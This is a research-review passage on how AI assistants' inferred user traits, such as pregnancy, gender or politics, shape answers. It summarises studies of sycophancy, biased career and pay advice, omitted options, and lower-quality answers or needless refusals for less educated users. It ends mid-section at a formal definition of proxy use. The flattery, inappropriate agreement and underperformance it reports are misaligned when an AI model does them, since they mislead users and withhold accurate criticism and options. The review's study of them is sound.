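That is a strong argument for letting users choose, but people who never open the settings get whatever default the provider picked. ITIF would deal with the remaining harm by holding companies responsible for bad outcomes, which works only if someone detects them. To detect one herself, the woman would need to know what the assistant tells people with the same record who are not pregnant.

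## Do inferred traits make assistants more agreeable?

Researchers can make this comparison more easily than the woman can. They ask a model the same question with and without information about the user and compare the answers. Several groups have used this method to study *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering a user who needs correction or a balanced answer.

Suppose the woman snaps at a colleague and asks her assistant whether she was wrong. The assistant has inferred that she is pregnant and sleeping badly, and it tells her that anyone would have lost patience. Even a strict disclosure limit permits this answer, because it doesn't reveal what the assistant inferred. But if the assistant would have advised another user to apologise, she has missed some useful criticism because of the inference.

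Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, distinguish two kinds of sycophancy. *Agreement sycophancy* is excessive support for a user's good opinion of himself, such as telling him that he handled a quarrel perfectly when he didn't. *Perspective sycophancy* is excessive mirroring of a user's viewpoint, such as explaining tax policy to a conservative from a conservative angle without saying that he is right. People will disagree about when ordinary tailoring becomes excessive. Other researchers define sycophancy in similar ways. *PersistBench* (2026) includes undue alignment with traits that the assistant has only inferred, and *OP-Bench* (2026) treats sycophancy as one type of over-personalisation.

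### Personal advice after two weeks of real use

Jain and colleagues recruited 38 students at US colleges, who used a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks in place of their usual assistant. They asked it about coursework, recipes, money, health and other topics. On average, they sent 90 queries over ten different days, but one person sent 14 and another sent 277.

The researchers then gave five models ten personal problems from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who behaved badly. In all ten, readers had blamed the person asking. ChatGPT rewrote the problems so that any student could plausibly have sent them. In one, a traveller with a European visa spends the night in a hotel and leaves a friend who has no visa stuck in the airport for 17 hours. In another, a guest at a friend's family Christmas refuses to watch *The Sound of Music*.

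Each model answered without context, and then with either a participant's full conversations or a memory profile. The profile was a description of up to 20 sentences that a model wrote from those conversations. GPT-4o judged whether each answer suggested that the asker had done anything wrong, and the researchers counted answers that did not as agreement sycophancy.

| Model | Rate without context | Change with the user's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
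|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

Adding a memory profile raised the share of answers in which Gemini 2.5 Pro found no fault from 30% to about 75%, even though the facts in the question stayed the same.

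It is less clear that the participants' traits caused the increase in agreeableness. The prompt that supplied the profile also told the model to respond based on the user's personality traits, while the prompt that supplied the conversations did not. Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction to personalise mattered more than the information. They also asked participants how accurately Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini could describe their personality, and found that the models were no more agreeable towards the people they described well. With 38 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest link, but one would expect a clearer link if knowing the user were the main cause.

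A further test points the same way. The researchers replaced the conversations with unrelated chats of the same length, which contained nothing about the user. Agreement still rose by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama, so much of what the real conversations did to these models may come simply from having a long text in front of the question. (The Llama figures are the least reliable, because the model produced gibberish with many of the contexts and the researchers had to exclude those.)

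The scoring has weaknesses too. GPT-4o's verdicts matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time on a sample of 300 answers. That is respectable, since the annotators agreed with one another only about 75% of the time, but the sample included no answers written with a memory profile, where the largest changes occurred. The Reddit verdicts are also an unreliable standard once a post has lost most of its detail. One of the ten askers wanted to leave a Super Bowl party with under two minutes left and the result already decided, and a model can find no fault with this without flattering the asker. Some changes in the advice are also not mistakes. If a profile describes someone as very introverted, there is some reason to judge her more gently for declining to be in a friend's wedding party.

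### Political explanations

The same study tested perspective sycophancy by asking Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten subjects, such as abortion, immigration and taxes. Participants saw two answers side by side in random order, one written with access to their conversations and one without, and rated how close each was to their own views on a four-point scale.

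On average, the conversations made no significant difference. The researchers then looked at how accurately each model could infer participants' politics, using participants' ratings of the models' guesses. GPT-4.1 Mini's guess was at least somewhat accurate for 71% of participants and Claude's for 45%, although most had used the chatbot for everyday tasks. In one example from the survey, a model inferred that a participant who cared about accurate data and health details was probably a pragmatic moderate.

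When a model could infer someone's views, its explanations were closer to those views. People the model described very accurately rated its personalised answers between a quarter and half a point higher than did people whose politics it would not guess.

This part of the study comes closest to inferred traits, and a disclosure limit would help least here. A model asked about election integrity may propose photo ID for voters or mandatory paper ballots. Either is a proper answer for any reader, even if the model always gives users the one that suits their party.

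The result is a correlation, though, and has another plausible explanation. GPT-4.1 Mini's ordinary answers already scored 3.2 out of 4 for similarity to participants' views. A model that tends to guess "pragmatic moderate" will be right about people who like moderate proposals, and those people would have rated its answers highly anyway. The regression Jain and colleagues describe has no term that would separate this from real tailoring. Separating the two would require giving the model a different person's conversations and seeing whether its explanations moved towards that person's views.

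### Profiles that fit the user and profiles that don't

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) made a swap of this kind on a much larger scale and also tried to count only unwarranted agreement. Their test set, SycoDrift, has 3,298 messages from 953 invented people, and every message contains a claim labelled as false, contested or impossible to verify.

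Claude Opus 4.5 wrote each message after reading a description of the person and looking for a trait that would make disagreement awkward, such as a professional qualification or a political identity. In one message, a student has built a college application essay around the claim that universities with gender-inclusive housing have fewer mental health crises. The essay is due in three days, and the student asks whether this is the right approach. A good answer would say that the evidence doesn't support the claim.

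Gemini 3.1 Pro graded each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, then used the label to decide whether the claim had needed a challenge. An answer that failed to challenge a claim that needed it counted as *inappropriate agreement*. The grader matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 answers. In all 24 disagreements, it had flagged an answer that the majority accepted, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower than the reported ones. This matters less for comparisons between conditions, because the same grader scored all of them and was not told which condition an answer came from.

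The researchers tested 14 models and varied what each one read before the message:

| What the model read first | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of the user | +6.97 points |
| A profile of a very different person | +0.35 points (not significant) |
| A long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.45 points |
| The user's own earlier conversations | +1.70 points |
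| A different person's conversations | about +2.2 points |
| The user's profile, then the maths conversation | +2.42 points |
| The user's profile, then the user's conversations | +3.53 points |

The user's own profile raised the average rate from about 22% to 29%. The rate went up in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini.

The comparison between the two profiles is the best evidence here that a user's traits matter. Both profiles are the same kind of paragraph about a person, in the same place, so neither the extra text nor the presence of a profile can explain the gap between them. Two other models scored how strongly the profiles indicated that the user dislikes disagreement, in case this alone explained the effect of the matching profiles. The scores were only weakly related to the size of the effect.

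Still, the comparison doesn't isolate any single trait, because the researchers chose the other person to be as different as possible in age, gender, occupation, politics and ethnicity. Some of the mismatched profiles must also have clashed with the message. For example, a model given a retired engineer's profile and a question about a college application may reasonably disregard the profile. And because Claude had written each message around a trait in the matching profile, the two fitted together better than a real memory and question usually would. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say their figures probably overstate the effect in ordinary use.

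SycoDrift contains no claims that are simply true, so it cannot show whether a profile also makes models quicker to agree with users who are right, or whether a model scores very low partly because it contradicts users whether or not they are right.

### When the trait is only implied

The profiles in SycoDrift state the user's traits outright, so they are a fair stand-in for a saved entry such as "User is pregnant", which began as an inference but reads like a fact once it is in the prompt. They poorly represent traits that the model has to work out from old chats. The invented people's earlier conversations are a closer test of that case because they mostly reveal preferences indirectly, for instance through an allergy that comes up while the assistant is polishing an email.

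These conversations raised inappropriate agreement by only 1.7 points, and a stranger's conversations raised it slightly more. So personal conversation seems to make models more agreeable, whoever it is about. Even when personal exchanges made up only about a tenth of the text and maths the rest, the increase was 2.4 points. This may be because the model continues the friendly, accommodating tone of the earlier replies, though the study didn't test this.

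Jain and colleagues found no link between how much a model agreed with a user and how accurate its picture of the user's personality was. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested many user profiles on the same questions and found that only 5.5% of the sycophancy was specific to a few profiles.

This is inconvenient for supporters of a use limit, because a rule that tells an assistant to ignore a user's health or politics would not reduce an effect that comes merely from chatting about personal matters. The rule might help with a stated profile, where the content clearly made a difference. The profile had the largest effect when it came directly before the question. With about 32,000 tokens of text in between (a token is a word or part of one), it added 3.9 points if that text was about maths and 1.8 if it was the user's own conversations. The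 distance may have weakened the profile's effect, or the conversations may already have supplied the same information. In a product, this would make the first question of a new chat the riskiest, because the software has just loaded the profile and there is little else in the prompt.

### Whether better training is enough

These results may be a reason not to use traits when answering questions that call for judgement. The Meta researchers lean this way, suggesting that systems may need to withhold a user's profile, or summarise it differently, when a task calls for correction or disagreement. This is in effect a limit on use, meant to protect accuracy instead of privacy.

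The other reading is that the problem comes from how companies train their models, and that better training will remove it. The wide differences between models support this. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either conversations or profiles, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed inappropriately less than 1% of the time even with a matching profile. GPT-4o's rate rose from 28% to 46%, while that of its successor, GPT-5.2, rose from about 5% to 8%. If one model can read a profile and still correct its user, there seems little need to hide the profile.

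There is also direct evidence that training can cause the problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them into impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, which weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately produced a milder version by training versions of a small Llama model to score well on values such as supportiveness and social harmony, as rated by an automatic judge. These models agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than models trained to the opposite standards.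 The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to have this effect, so the experiment shows that training can cause inappropriate agreement but doesn't measure how often it does.

But newer models can be more sensitive. With a matching profile, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose by about 9 points, compared with about 2 for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model still had a lower rate overall (34% against 50%), so training had reduced the fault in general, but more of what remained depended on who was asking. Claude's low scores can also rise when the model has context about the user. When users had signalled that they did not want to hear disagreement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed inappropriately 0.2% of the time without context and 5.7% of the time after their earlier conversations. The same conversations lowered GPT-5.2's rate from 12.3% to 6.4%.

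Research on users' stated beliefs poses the most serious problem for the training view. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken view, passed them through three commercial memory systems, and then asked a model a question on the same subject. They counted how often the model adopted the user's mistake on questions it had answered correctly without any context. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did this 5.7% of the time when it could read the whole earlier conversation and 41.2% when it saw only the entries saved by one system, Mem0. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 1.6% and 40.2%. On science and medicine, the increase was much smaller, from 1.1% to 3.5% for GPT-5.2.

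So the two models that did well on SycoDrift did badly here, with an average of just over one saved entry before the question. A stated belief is not an inferred trait, and a model might take the user's principle as the standard it should apply to a moral question. Even so, the models' resistance to one form of the problem evidently didn't carry over to another. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness on factual questions. When a false memory was placed before a question, such as a user's recollection from school that the Great Wall is visible from space, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56% to 40%.

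Bensal and colleagues trace much of the effect to how the systems write memories. The systems tend to save what the user said and drop what the assistant replied, so they keep the user's mistake without the correction. With Mem0, it made almost no difference whether the assistant had originally supported the user or pushed back. When the researchers replaced the saved entries with a short summary of both sides of the conversation, the rate on moral questions fell from 41% to 13%, and the model recalled ordinary facts just as well. This fix changes what is saved, rather than limiting how the model uses it or training the model better. Stored beliefs also helped when they were correct, often leading a model to correct its own wrong answers.

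On balance, the evidence supports the training view on the size of the effect, which varies too much between models to be an unavoidable result of knowing the user. It does not support the claim that training has made use limits unnecessary, because the best scores come from particular tests, and the same models failed when the information arrived in another form.

An inferred trait can change more than how much an assistant agrees with a user. An assistant that advises a woman to wait a year for a promotion because it infers she is pregnant isn't flattering her, and she may have hoped to hear the opposite. Training the model never to endorse a false claim could leave this advice unchanged. The training view therefore answers one argument for use limits, but the argument from career advice needs a separate reply.

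### An experiment that would decide between them

None of these studies directly compared better training with a use limit. A company could do so by training two versions of one model, giving only one of them extra training against sycophancy. Both versions would answer the same questions twice, first after reading a real user's history that implies a trait but never states it, and then after reading a copy in which only the revealing messages differ. For example, a question about folic acid would become one about vitamin D. Changing only those messages avoids SycoDrift's problem of changing everything about the user at once. The company would then repeat the test on both versions with a use limit in place, either as an instruction or as a filter on what reaches the model.

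The test should include questions where the user is right, because a model that contradicts everyone would get a perfect score if the user were always wrong. The people judging the answers should not know which history the model has read. The test should also include some subjects and memory formats that the extra training never covered, given what happened to Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Mem0.

If the specially trained version treats both histories alike, and adding the limit changes nothing, training is enough to prevent this harm. If it still agrees more readily with one user than with the other, and the limit closes the gap, the limit prevents harm that training did not. The researchers would have to decide beforehand how small a gap counts as no gap, because a result that is "not significant", like GPT-5.1's with 38 participants, is compatible with a real difference.

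The limit could also fail to close the gap, for example if the gap comes from the model's tone rather than the trait. Or it could close the gap but also remove differences that should remain. The question about ibuprofen belongs in the set to test for this, because the two histories should produce different answers to it.

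## Do inferred traits give different people different answers?

To find out whether a trait such as pregnancy changes an assistant's career advice, researchers have to compare what it recommends to people who differ only in that trait. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) made this comparison for job negotiations in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*. Their study is close to the woman's case, although it tested gender rather than pregnancy.

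### Pay targets and parental leave

The researchers sent 80,000 requests to four models: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The candidates had the same qualifications and experience for the same jobs, and only a first name and matching pronouns indicated their gender. No request mentioned children or what the candidate wanted. Each model suggested a target salary and ranked 25 things the candidate could negotiate.

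All four models set higher targets for men. The gap ranged from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude, so the average of $5,820 doesn't describe any one model well. The models also ranked items differently for men and women. The odds of a higher ranking were 2.26 times as high for women as for men for parental leave, and 2.32 times as high for remote work. The models were more likely to rank company shares, relocation assistance and a pay rise near the top for men. The researchers also asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each item with a caregiver or a breadwinner. The more strongly people linked an item to caregiving, the more the models tended to favour it for women (a rank correlation of 0.71 in absolute value).

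A woman who is told to ask about parental leave has no reason to be suspicious, because leave belongs on any sensible list of things to ask about. She would notice the difference only if she saw a man's list, which starts with shares. An assistant can reorder its options in this way even under a strict disclosure limit.

A name with pronouns nearly states someone's gender, so the experiment shows what models do with a trait once they have it, but shows little about traits they infer from old chats. Born and colleagues also describe many of the differences for single items as modest, and they did not test whether people follow the advice.

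### Options that drop out of an answer

An omission is even harder to notice than a changed order. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (August 2026) measured omissions with a test called PRISK. The researchers asked 13 models each question under four conditions: with no context, with a user profile, with passages retrieved from memory, and with both the profile and the passages. The profiles listed ten attributes, including age, gender, job, income, physical and mental health, and a preference. The memories were invented conversations that were related to the question but did not help answer it.

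PRISK has three measures, each on a scale from 0 to 100, where a lower score means that the context changed the answer more:

- *Irrelevant personalization* is bringing in personal details that the question doesn't need. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked how two measures of national income differ, told a retired police officer that one of them was rather like crime statistics.
- *Preference narrowing* is leaving out useful options. The researchers pooled the options that a model gave to 50 invented users, and another model decided which would be useful to each user. The score is the share of those useful options that the user's own answers included.
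- *Sycophantic bias* is taking the user's side, or shifting towards the user's views.

| Average over 13 models | Irrelevant personalization | Useful options included | Sycophantic bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 99.9 | 81.3 | 86.9 |
| Profile | 50.9 | 43.5 | 30.9 |
| Retrieved memory | 95.4 | 55.0 | 67.3 |
| Both | 54.0 | 39.6 | 25.3 |

With both a profile and memory, the scores were 45.9, 41.7 and 61.7 points lower than with no context. The profile caused most of the drop, and adding memory to it made fairly little difference.

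With both kinds of context, GPT-5.4 mini still scored 96.5 for irrelevant personalization, so it almost never brought up personal details without need. But the share of useful options it included fell from 86.5% to 39.1%. This matters for disclosure limits because someone who checked the answers only for unnecessary mentions of the user would have found almost nothing wrong.

To find out who misses which options, the researchers calculated an *attribute exclusion rate* (AER):

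AER = ExcRate(k = a) − ExcRate(k ≠ a)

Here k is an attribute, such as health, and a is one of its values, such as "poor". ExcRate is the share of users in a group for whom an option would have been useful but was missing from the answer. If a model wrongly leaves out consulting for 60% of users in poor health and 20% of everyone else, the AER is 0.4. If the two rates are equal, the AER is zero.

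When users asked about ways to earn extra money, the answers steered women towards handicrafts and people aged 22 or younger towards online surveys and small digital tasks. Users in poor physical health were less likely to hear about consulting. The researchers interpret a high AER as evidence that the attribute causes the omission, but the formula can't establish that because the invented users differed in many attributes at once. A young user, for example, is also more likely to be a student with little money. The result also depends on the model that judged usefulness. Its instructions gave consulting as an example of something still reasonable for a person with a physical illness, which seems right but is itself a judgment. Human checkers agreed with the model's choices about 84% of the time.

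People who rated the answers hardly noticed the loss, probably because they didn't know which options were missing. In this part of the test, they gave answers written without context an average of 4.6 out of 5 for usefulness and answers written with both kinds of context 4.3, although the latter contained about half as many of the useful options.

The researchers also told models to consider whether they needed the profile and memory before answering. This removed most of the visible personalisation but left most of the omissions. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant personalisation rose from 15.6 to 91.0, but the share of useful options it included rose only from 30.6% to 38.9%, compared with 83.0% without that context.

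### Influence that a reader cannot trace

In PRISK's sycophancy tests, adding a profile similarly changed the answers of GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but an automatic judge could seldom trace the change to anything in the profile. GPT-5.4 mini's sycophancy test score fell from 99.5 to 64.6 when the profile was added. The judge, which was separate from the one used for that score, read the profile and the answer and decided whether one of the user's preferences had clearly shaped the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, its ratings averaged only 0.02 for GPT-5.4 mini and 0.22 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

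Here the profile influenced the answers without being mentioned, and the design of the test suggests why this is hard to catch. The judge that detected the shift could compare each answer with one written without the profile. The judge that looked for the cause had no such comparison, and neither does an ordinary user. Some of the difference between the judges' results may still come from their different instructions, since an answer can spare the user criticism without reflecting any particular preference.

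PRISK's profiles state the user's traits. Researchers use the term *implicit personalization* for when a model changes its answer because of cues to who the user is, without being told or asked to. *Reading Between the Prompts* studied this in three small open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, using 14,000 scripted conversations. The simulated users asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits, some of them stereotypically associated with a group.

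The researchers trained probes on introductions in which users stated their age, gender, race or social class, or gave no such information. They applied the probes to conversations in which users stated none of these traits. After six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, the probe for Gemma classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

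When users asked directly, for example "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. But when a user asked for a story about attending a festival from "my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. So users can't reliably find out what an assistant has inferred by asking it, even when the inference affects its other answers.

Telling the model the truth didn't always help either. Some users stated their gender and then discussed topics stereotypical of another. The probe for Llama then indicated the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations. Gemma's answers to indirect questions also mentioned the stereotyped gender 8 to 26 percentage points more often. If newer assistants behave the same way, the woman could explain that the folic acid was for her sister and still get advice meant for someone who is pregnant.

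The probe results warrant some caution because the probes for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child" even in neutral conversations, which contained no clue to the user's age. The models' own answers are better evidence, and they showed an effect for fewer groups.

### Political leanings in ChatGPT

In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) tested ChatGPT running GPT-4o. They gave it opinions on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes that are typical of Republican or Democratic voters in the United States, without naming a party. They put the opinions in ChatGPT's memory in some tests and in the user's standing instructions in others. They then asked eight questions on other subjects, each in a new chat.

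When users' opinions were in their standing instructions and they asked for three ways to improve the world, ChatGPT told the Republican user to support families through church programmes, avoid overregulation and secure national borders. It told the Democratic user to invest in education for girls and marginalised communities, act on climate change and promote human rights. When the opinions were in memory, ChatGPT told everyone that voter registration was necessary, but mentioned problems with the current system only to the Democratic user. Its answers about the effects of climate change were much the same for everyone.

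Each difference could be due to chance, because the researchers asked most questions only once per condition. They also measured the overlap between answers by dividing the number of distinct words two answers share by the number that occur in either. The Republican user's answers with memory overlapped by 0.23 with the same user's answers with standing instructions, and by 0.24 with the Democratic user's answers with memory. The Republican user's two sets of answers were therefore no more alike than answers given to users with opposing politics. The Democratic user's two sets overlapped more, by 0.30, but each was about as close to the answers ChatGPT gave when it had no information about a user's opinions (0.31 and 0.32). Shared vocabulary is a crude measure of political content, but the study would have needed many repetitions of each question to separate the effect of a user's politics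 from ordinary variation.

PRISK provides firmer evidence that a user's preference can determine the answer. When the researchers reversed the preference in a profile, for instance from one school of philosophy to its rival, 94.8% of the answers switched sides. But those users had stated their preferences, so the model didn't have to infer them.

### Less accurate answers

Differences in factual answers are easier to judge than the differences in advice and opinions described so far, where several answers can be reasonable. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) put short biographies before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. On the misconception questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were all less accurate for users with little education and for non-native speakers of English.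 Claude refused to answer almost 11% of the questions from non-native speakers with little education, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. In one refusal, it said the terminology seemed to be outside the user's experience in a small village.

Those models are old, and the biographies were caricatures, as the researchers acknowledge. More recent work uses subtler cues. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) translated real Chinese requests for help with writing into English at different levels of fluency. They tested 34 open models on 5,000 of these translations. When one aspect of fluency, such as vocabulary or spelling, was one point higher on a four-point scale, the response scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point quality scale. By comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. Each aspect has a small effect, but someone who writes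 poor English usually scores low on several.

This could happen because the model concludes that the user is foreign and makes less effort, or because it finds the request harder to understand, which involves no inferred trait. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. Comparisons between languages have the same problem. *NaijaFacts* (2026) found that leading models answered questions about Nigeria less accurately in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá than in English, and *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found worse answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew. Models have far less text to learn from in most of these languages, which could explain the gap without any guess about who is asking. If so, limiting how models use what they infer about users would not reduce it.

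### When a difference is warranted

Some answers should differ between users, as with the one about ibuprofen. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu suggest that health advice should vary by gender only if the illness does. More generally, a difference is warranted if the trait changes what is true, safe or available for this user, given what she asked, but not if the difference rests on a guess about what people like her want or can manage.

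If an assistant infers that a woman is pregnant, it has a good reason to change its answer about ibuprofen, because pregnancy changes the drug's risk. Pregnancy doesn't affect whether she is qualified for a promotion, and advising her to wait assumes that she would prefer a quieter year. But pregnancy can matter to the promotion, for example if her maternity pay depends on her recent earnings. A list of permitted topics therefore can't separate warranted differences from unwarranted ones, because a single answer about her career can contain both.

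The models in the negotiation study ranked parental leave higher for women. Women take more leave on average, so this may be a fair guess about the group, but a particular candidate may not want children, and an assistant can ask her. Giving women a lower pay target is even harder to defend, since a woman gains nothing from aiming lower for the same job. If the assistant expects employers to react badly when women ask for more, it should tell her so and let her decide.

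An average difference between groups doesn't show whether the differences help or harm users. Suppose two assistants each answer the ibuprofen and promotion questions for a pregnant user and for another user. The first changes only its answer about ibuprofen, which protects the pregnant user. The second changes only its answer about the promotion, which holds her back. Both get the same score because each changed half of its answers. An assistant that changed neither answer would look perfectly fair by this measure, but it might recommend ibuprofen to the pregnant user.

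Differences between groups can also cancel out in an average, because a model can favour a group on one question and disfavour it on the next. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, took 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots and placed each one before the same questions about health, law, state benefits, politics and pay. They chose questions whose answers should not depend on who is asking, and a doctor checked the medical ones. In some of these subjects, Llama 3 and Qwen3 answered more than half of the questions significantly differently for Black and White users, or for women and men. Yet the average gap in recommended salary between any two groups was at most just over $400.

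Counting significant differences has the opposite weakness, because with thousands of conversations even a tiny difference can be significant. Kearney and colleagues also deliberately picked the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, and some people may have stated their identity in the earlier conversation. The direction of the differences also varies between studies. Llama 3 recommended slightly higher salaries to women in the Kearney study, while all four models in the negotiation study favoured men. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared several ways of signalling the same trait, including a direct statement, a name and a chat history. Most differences between age groups were close to zero, and some reversed direction when the cue changed, so a test that uses names can't replace one that uses memory.

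Before they see the answers, researchers have to decide for each question whether the trait should matter. PRISK does part of this, because it counts an omission only if the option would have been useful to that user. But it has no penalty for recommending something harmful, so an assistant that ignored every profile would still do well. A fair test also needs questions like the one about ibuprofen, where giving everyone the same answer would be a mistake.

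### The missing evidence from real use

Most of these experiments sent text directly to a model through a programming interface, without the memory system and hidden instructions of a finished product. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) warns that such results may not hold for the chatbots people use. It also cites a study in which the same prompts produced different responses in real users' ChatGPT and Gemini sessions than in direct calls to the models.

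Some research comes closer to real use. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), OpenAI examined bias linked to users' names, which ChatGPT can keep in its memory, but a name is only one cue. OpenAI also notes that a whole chat can't be replayed under a different name, because the user might have responded differently to a different first reply. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of companion chatbots, found that one model agreed with women's stated beliefs more often than with men's. The paper reports this finding as exploratory because some groups were small.

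Outsiders can't easily measure how inferred traits affect answers, because even the memory entries that Dash and colleagues collected don't show how ChatGPT would have answered without them. With users' consent, a company could answer their real questions several times, with and without the messages that imply a trait. It could then report how often an inferred pregnancy, illness or debt is included in the prompt for an unrelated question, and how often it changes the answer. To learn whether the change matters, the company would also have to ask people later what they did, such as whether they applied for a job they had asked about.

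## What counts as using a trait: a formal definition

Suppose the company behind the woman's assistant denies that her pregnancy affected the advice to wait for a promotion. It says the assistant only noticed that she had asked about folic acid and sleeping on her left side, and that users who ask such questions get more cautious career advice. Comparing the answers she got with those other people got could confirm this account, but whether the assistant used her pregnancy would still depend on what "using" a trait means.

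*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) proposed a mathematical definition of using a trait. The paper predates today's assistants and deals with programs that score people or choose advertisements. It introduced the term *use privacy* for norms on how a system may use information. It requires a system to "simulate ignorance" of a protected trait. For example, a system may be able to work out who is pregnant, but it must make decisions as if it could not. It can meet this standard by never making the inference or by keeping the inference out of its decisions.

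The standard limits use because nobody can guarantee that a company with detailed profiles will be unable to infer a pregnancy. It also covers *proxies*, meaning information that predicts a protected trait closely enough to stand in for it. Otherwise, a company barred from using pregnancy could use purchases of prenatal vitamins instead. The assistant company's defence therefore fails if the questions about folic acid and sleep predict pregnancy closely enough and affected the advice enough. The definition quantifies both conditions.

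### Four ways to choose an advertisement

Datta and colleagues imagine a retailer whose pregnant customers tend to buy certain products, such as prenatal vitamins and scent-free lotion, and tend not to buy others, such as alcohol and camping gear. It could choose whom to send advertisements in four ways:

- *Explicit use:* the retailer knows from prescriptions at its pharmacy who is pregnant, and sends those customers advertisements for baby products.
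- *Inferred use:* it has no such record, but sends the advertisements to customers who have bought both vitamins and lotion, which in this example identifies the pregnant ones.
- *No use:* it selects customers who have bought one product from each group, such as vitamins and camping gear, a combination unrelated to pregnancy.
- *Masked use:* it identifies pregnant customers by their purchases, but also sends the advertisements to other customers who never look at them.

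As an example of masking, suppose half of all customers look at advertisements, whether or not they are pregnant. The retailer sends baby advertisements to pregnant customers who look and to customers who aren't pregnant and don't look. Half of each group receives them, so a tester who compares pregnant customers with the rest finds no difference, just as if the retailer had not used pregnancy. But everyone who sees the advertisements does so because the retailer worked out that she is pregnant.

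Changing one customer's data doesn't distinguish the two cases either. Adding vitamins to a customer's purchases may change the advertisements in both, even though in the no-use case the change has nothing to do with pregnancy. Datta and colleagues therefore examine the program's internal steps. In the masked scheme, one of those steps picks out pregnant customers.

A tester who compared only the customers who look at advertisements would discover the scheme at once. But the tester would have to guess that the customers should be divided this way. With an assistant, differences between groups can cancel out in an average without anyone intending it.

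An operator can also deliberately make group averages equal without fixing the underlying bias. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) describes a racially biased policing model whose operator lowers the risk scores of some people in the disadvantaged group until the group averages match. The model still treats everyone else in that group as unfairly as before.

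### Association and influence

To define use, Datta and colleagues split a program in two. One part computes an intermediate result from the data the system has about a person. The rest takes that result, along with all the other data available to it, and produces the output. A program has *(ε, δ)-proxy use* of a trait if it contains an intermediate result whose association with the trait is at least ε and whose influence on the output is greater than δ. Both measures run from 0 to 1.

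The association between an intermediate result X and a trait Z is

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(X|Z) is the uncertainty left about the result once the trait is known, and H(Z|X) is the uncertainty left about the trait once the result is known. H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about both together. The association is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. Renaming the values doesn't change it, so a flag for "not pregnant" is as good a proxy as a flag for "pregnant".

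The formula requires prediction in both directions. A woman's whole chat history may reveal that she is pregnant, but her pregnancy predicts little about the rest of her chats. If one direction were enough, an assistant that used her history for anything would count as using her pregnancy, income and politics.

Information that fails this requirement can still be used to compute a result that meets it. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) gives the example of a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women. A locker number reveals its user's sex, but someone's sex doesn't reveal their locker number, so the number is a weak proxy. Datta and his co-authors told Tschantz that a program can use the number to compute which locker room it belongs to, and that this result is the proxy. Similarly, the result "has asked about folic acid and sleeping on her left side" may be a proxy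 for pregnancy, even though the woman's chat history isn't.

For influence, imagine taking one random user, replacing only the intermediate result with that of another random user, and checking whether the output changes. In symbols,

ι = Pr[f(U, X(U)) ≠ f(U, X(U′))]

U and U′ are everything the system knows about two users drawn independently, X(U) is the intermediate result for the first user, and f is the rest of the program. The influence ι is the probability that replacing X(U) with X(U′) changes the output.

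### A worked example

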